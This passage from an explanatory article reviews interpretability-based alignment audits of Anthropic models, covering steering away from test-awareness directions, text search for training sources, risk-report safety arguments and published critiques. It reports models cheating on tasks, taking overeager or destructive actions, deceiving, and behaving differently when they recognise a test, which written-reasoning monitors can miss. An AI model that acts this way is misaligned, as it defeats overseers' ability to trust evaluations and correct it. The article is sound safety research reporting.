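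When the researchers suppressed directions related to testing and monitoring, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests. Even then, it misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. Random control vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

The same experiment on Opus 4.6 had given similar results, and Zvi Mowshowitz offers two possible interpretations in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or it may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same outside tests. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is true.

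Anthropic had less success explaining how later training had changed Mythos Preview. Its researchers had the pretrained and final models continue the same misaligned transcripts. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but was somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The researchers could not attribute these changes to particular latents, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, they traced the behaviour to training examples by searching for key phrases or commands.

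That text search served the same purpose as influence functions. It needs far less computation but misses examples with different wording. Anthropic lists neither influence functions nor activation patching among its recurring methods for Mythos Preview. Steering, which doesn't need a matched second run, mostly replaced patching, although the researchers sometimes used gradients to find the latents that mattered, much as attribution patching does. The researchers also used feature visualization in its simplest form, reading the passages that activate each latent most.

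### How much the evidence adds to a safety claim

Developers use audits like these to argue that a model is safe enough to release. In its risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic concludes that the model does not have dangerous, coherent goals and is not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. The company also bases this kind of argument on evidence other than model internals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to think that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the details of how the models were trained, and the alignment assessment. It separately argues that monitoring and other safeguards would limit the damage if such misalignment had been missed.

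Used this way, evidence from a model's internals must be partly independent of the other evidence, though it need not be conclusive. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether it is independent enough. The paper argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write, that Anthropic underestimates test awareness, and that most of the evaluators come from the same family as the model. They may agree because they share assumptions. The paper concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

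NLAs help auditors study reasoning that a model doesn't write out, but they make the problem of shared assumptions worse. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study, it learns its style from another Claude model, and Claude models also graded much of its output in these audits. A blind spot shared by all Claude models could affect every stage. Checks that don't rely on a Claude model's judgement, such as finding the mistranslated training examples, are therefore stronger evidence than another model's agreement.

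Szablewski and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the methods work. Their best results generally came from comparing a model with a version of it from before it had the quirk, and a newly developed model may have no suitable counterpart. They also found little useful signal from SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their tool only as a way to generate hypotheses for other methods to check. The language-switching case supports that use, but it gives little reason to treat descriptions that show no problems as a sign that a model is safe.

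Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.
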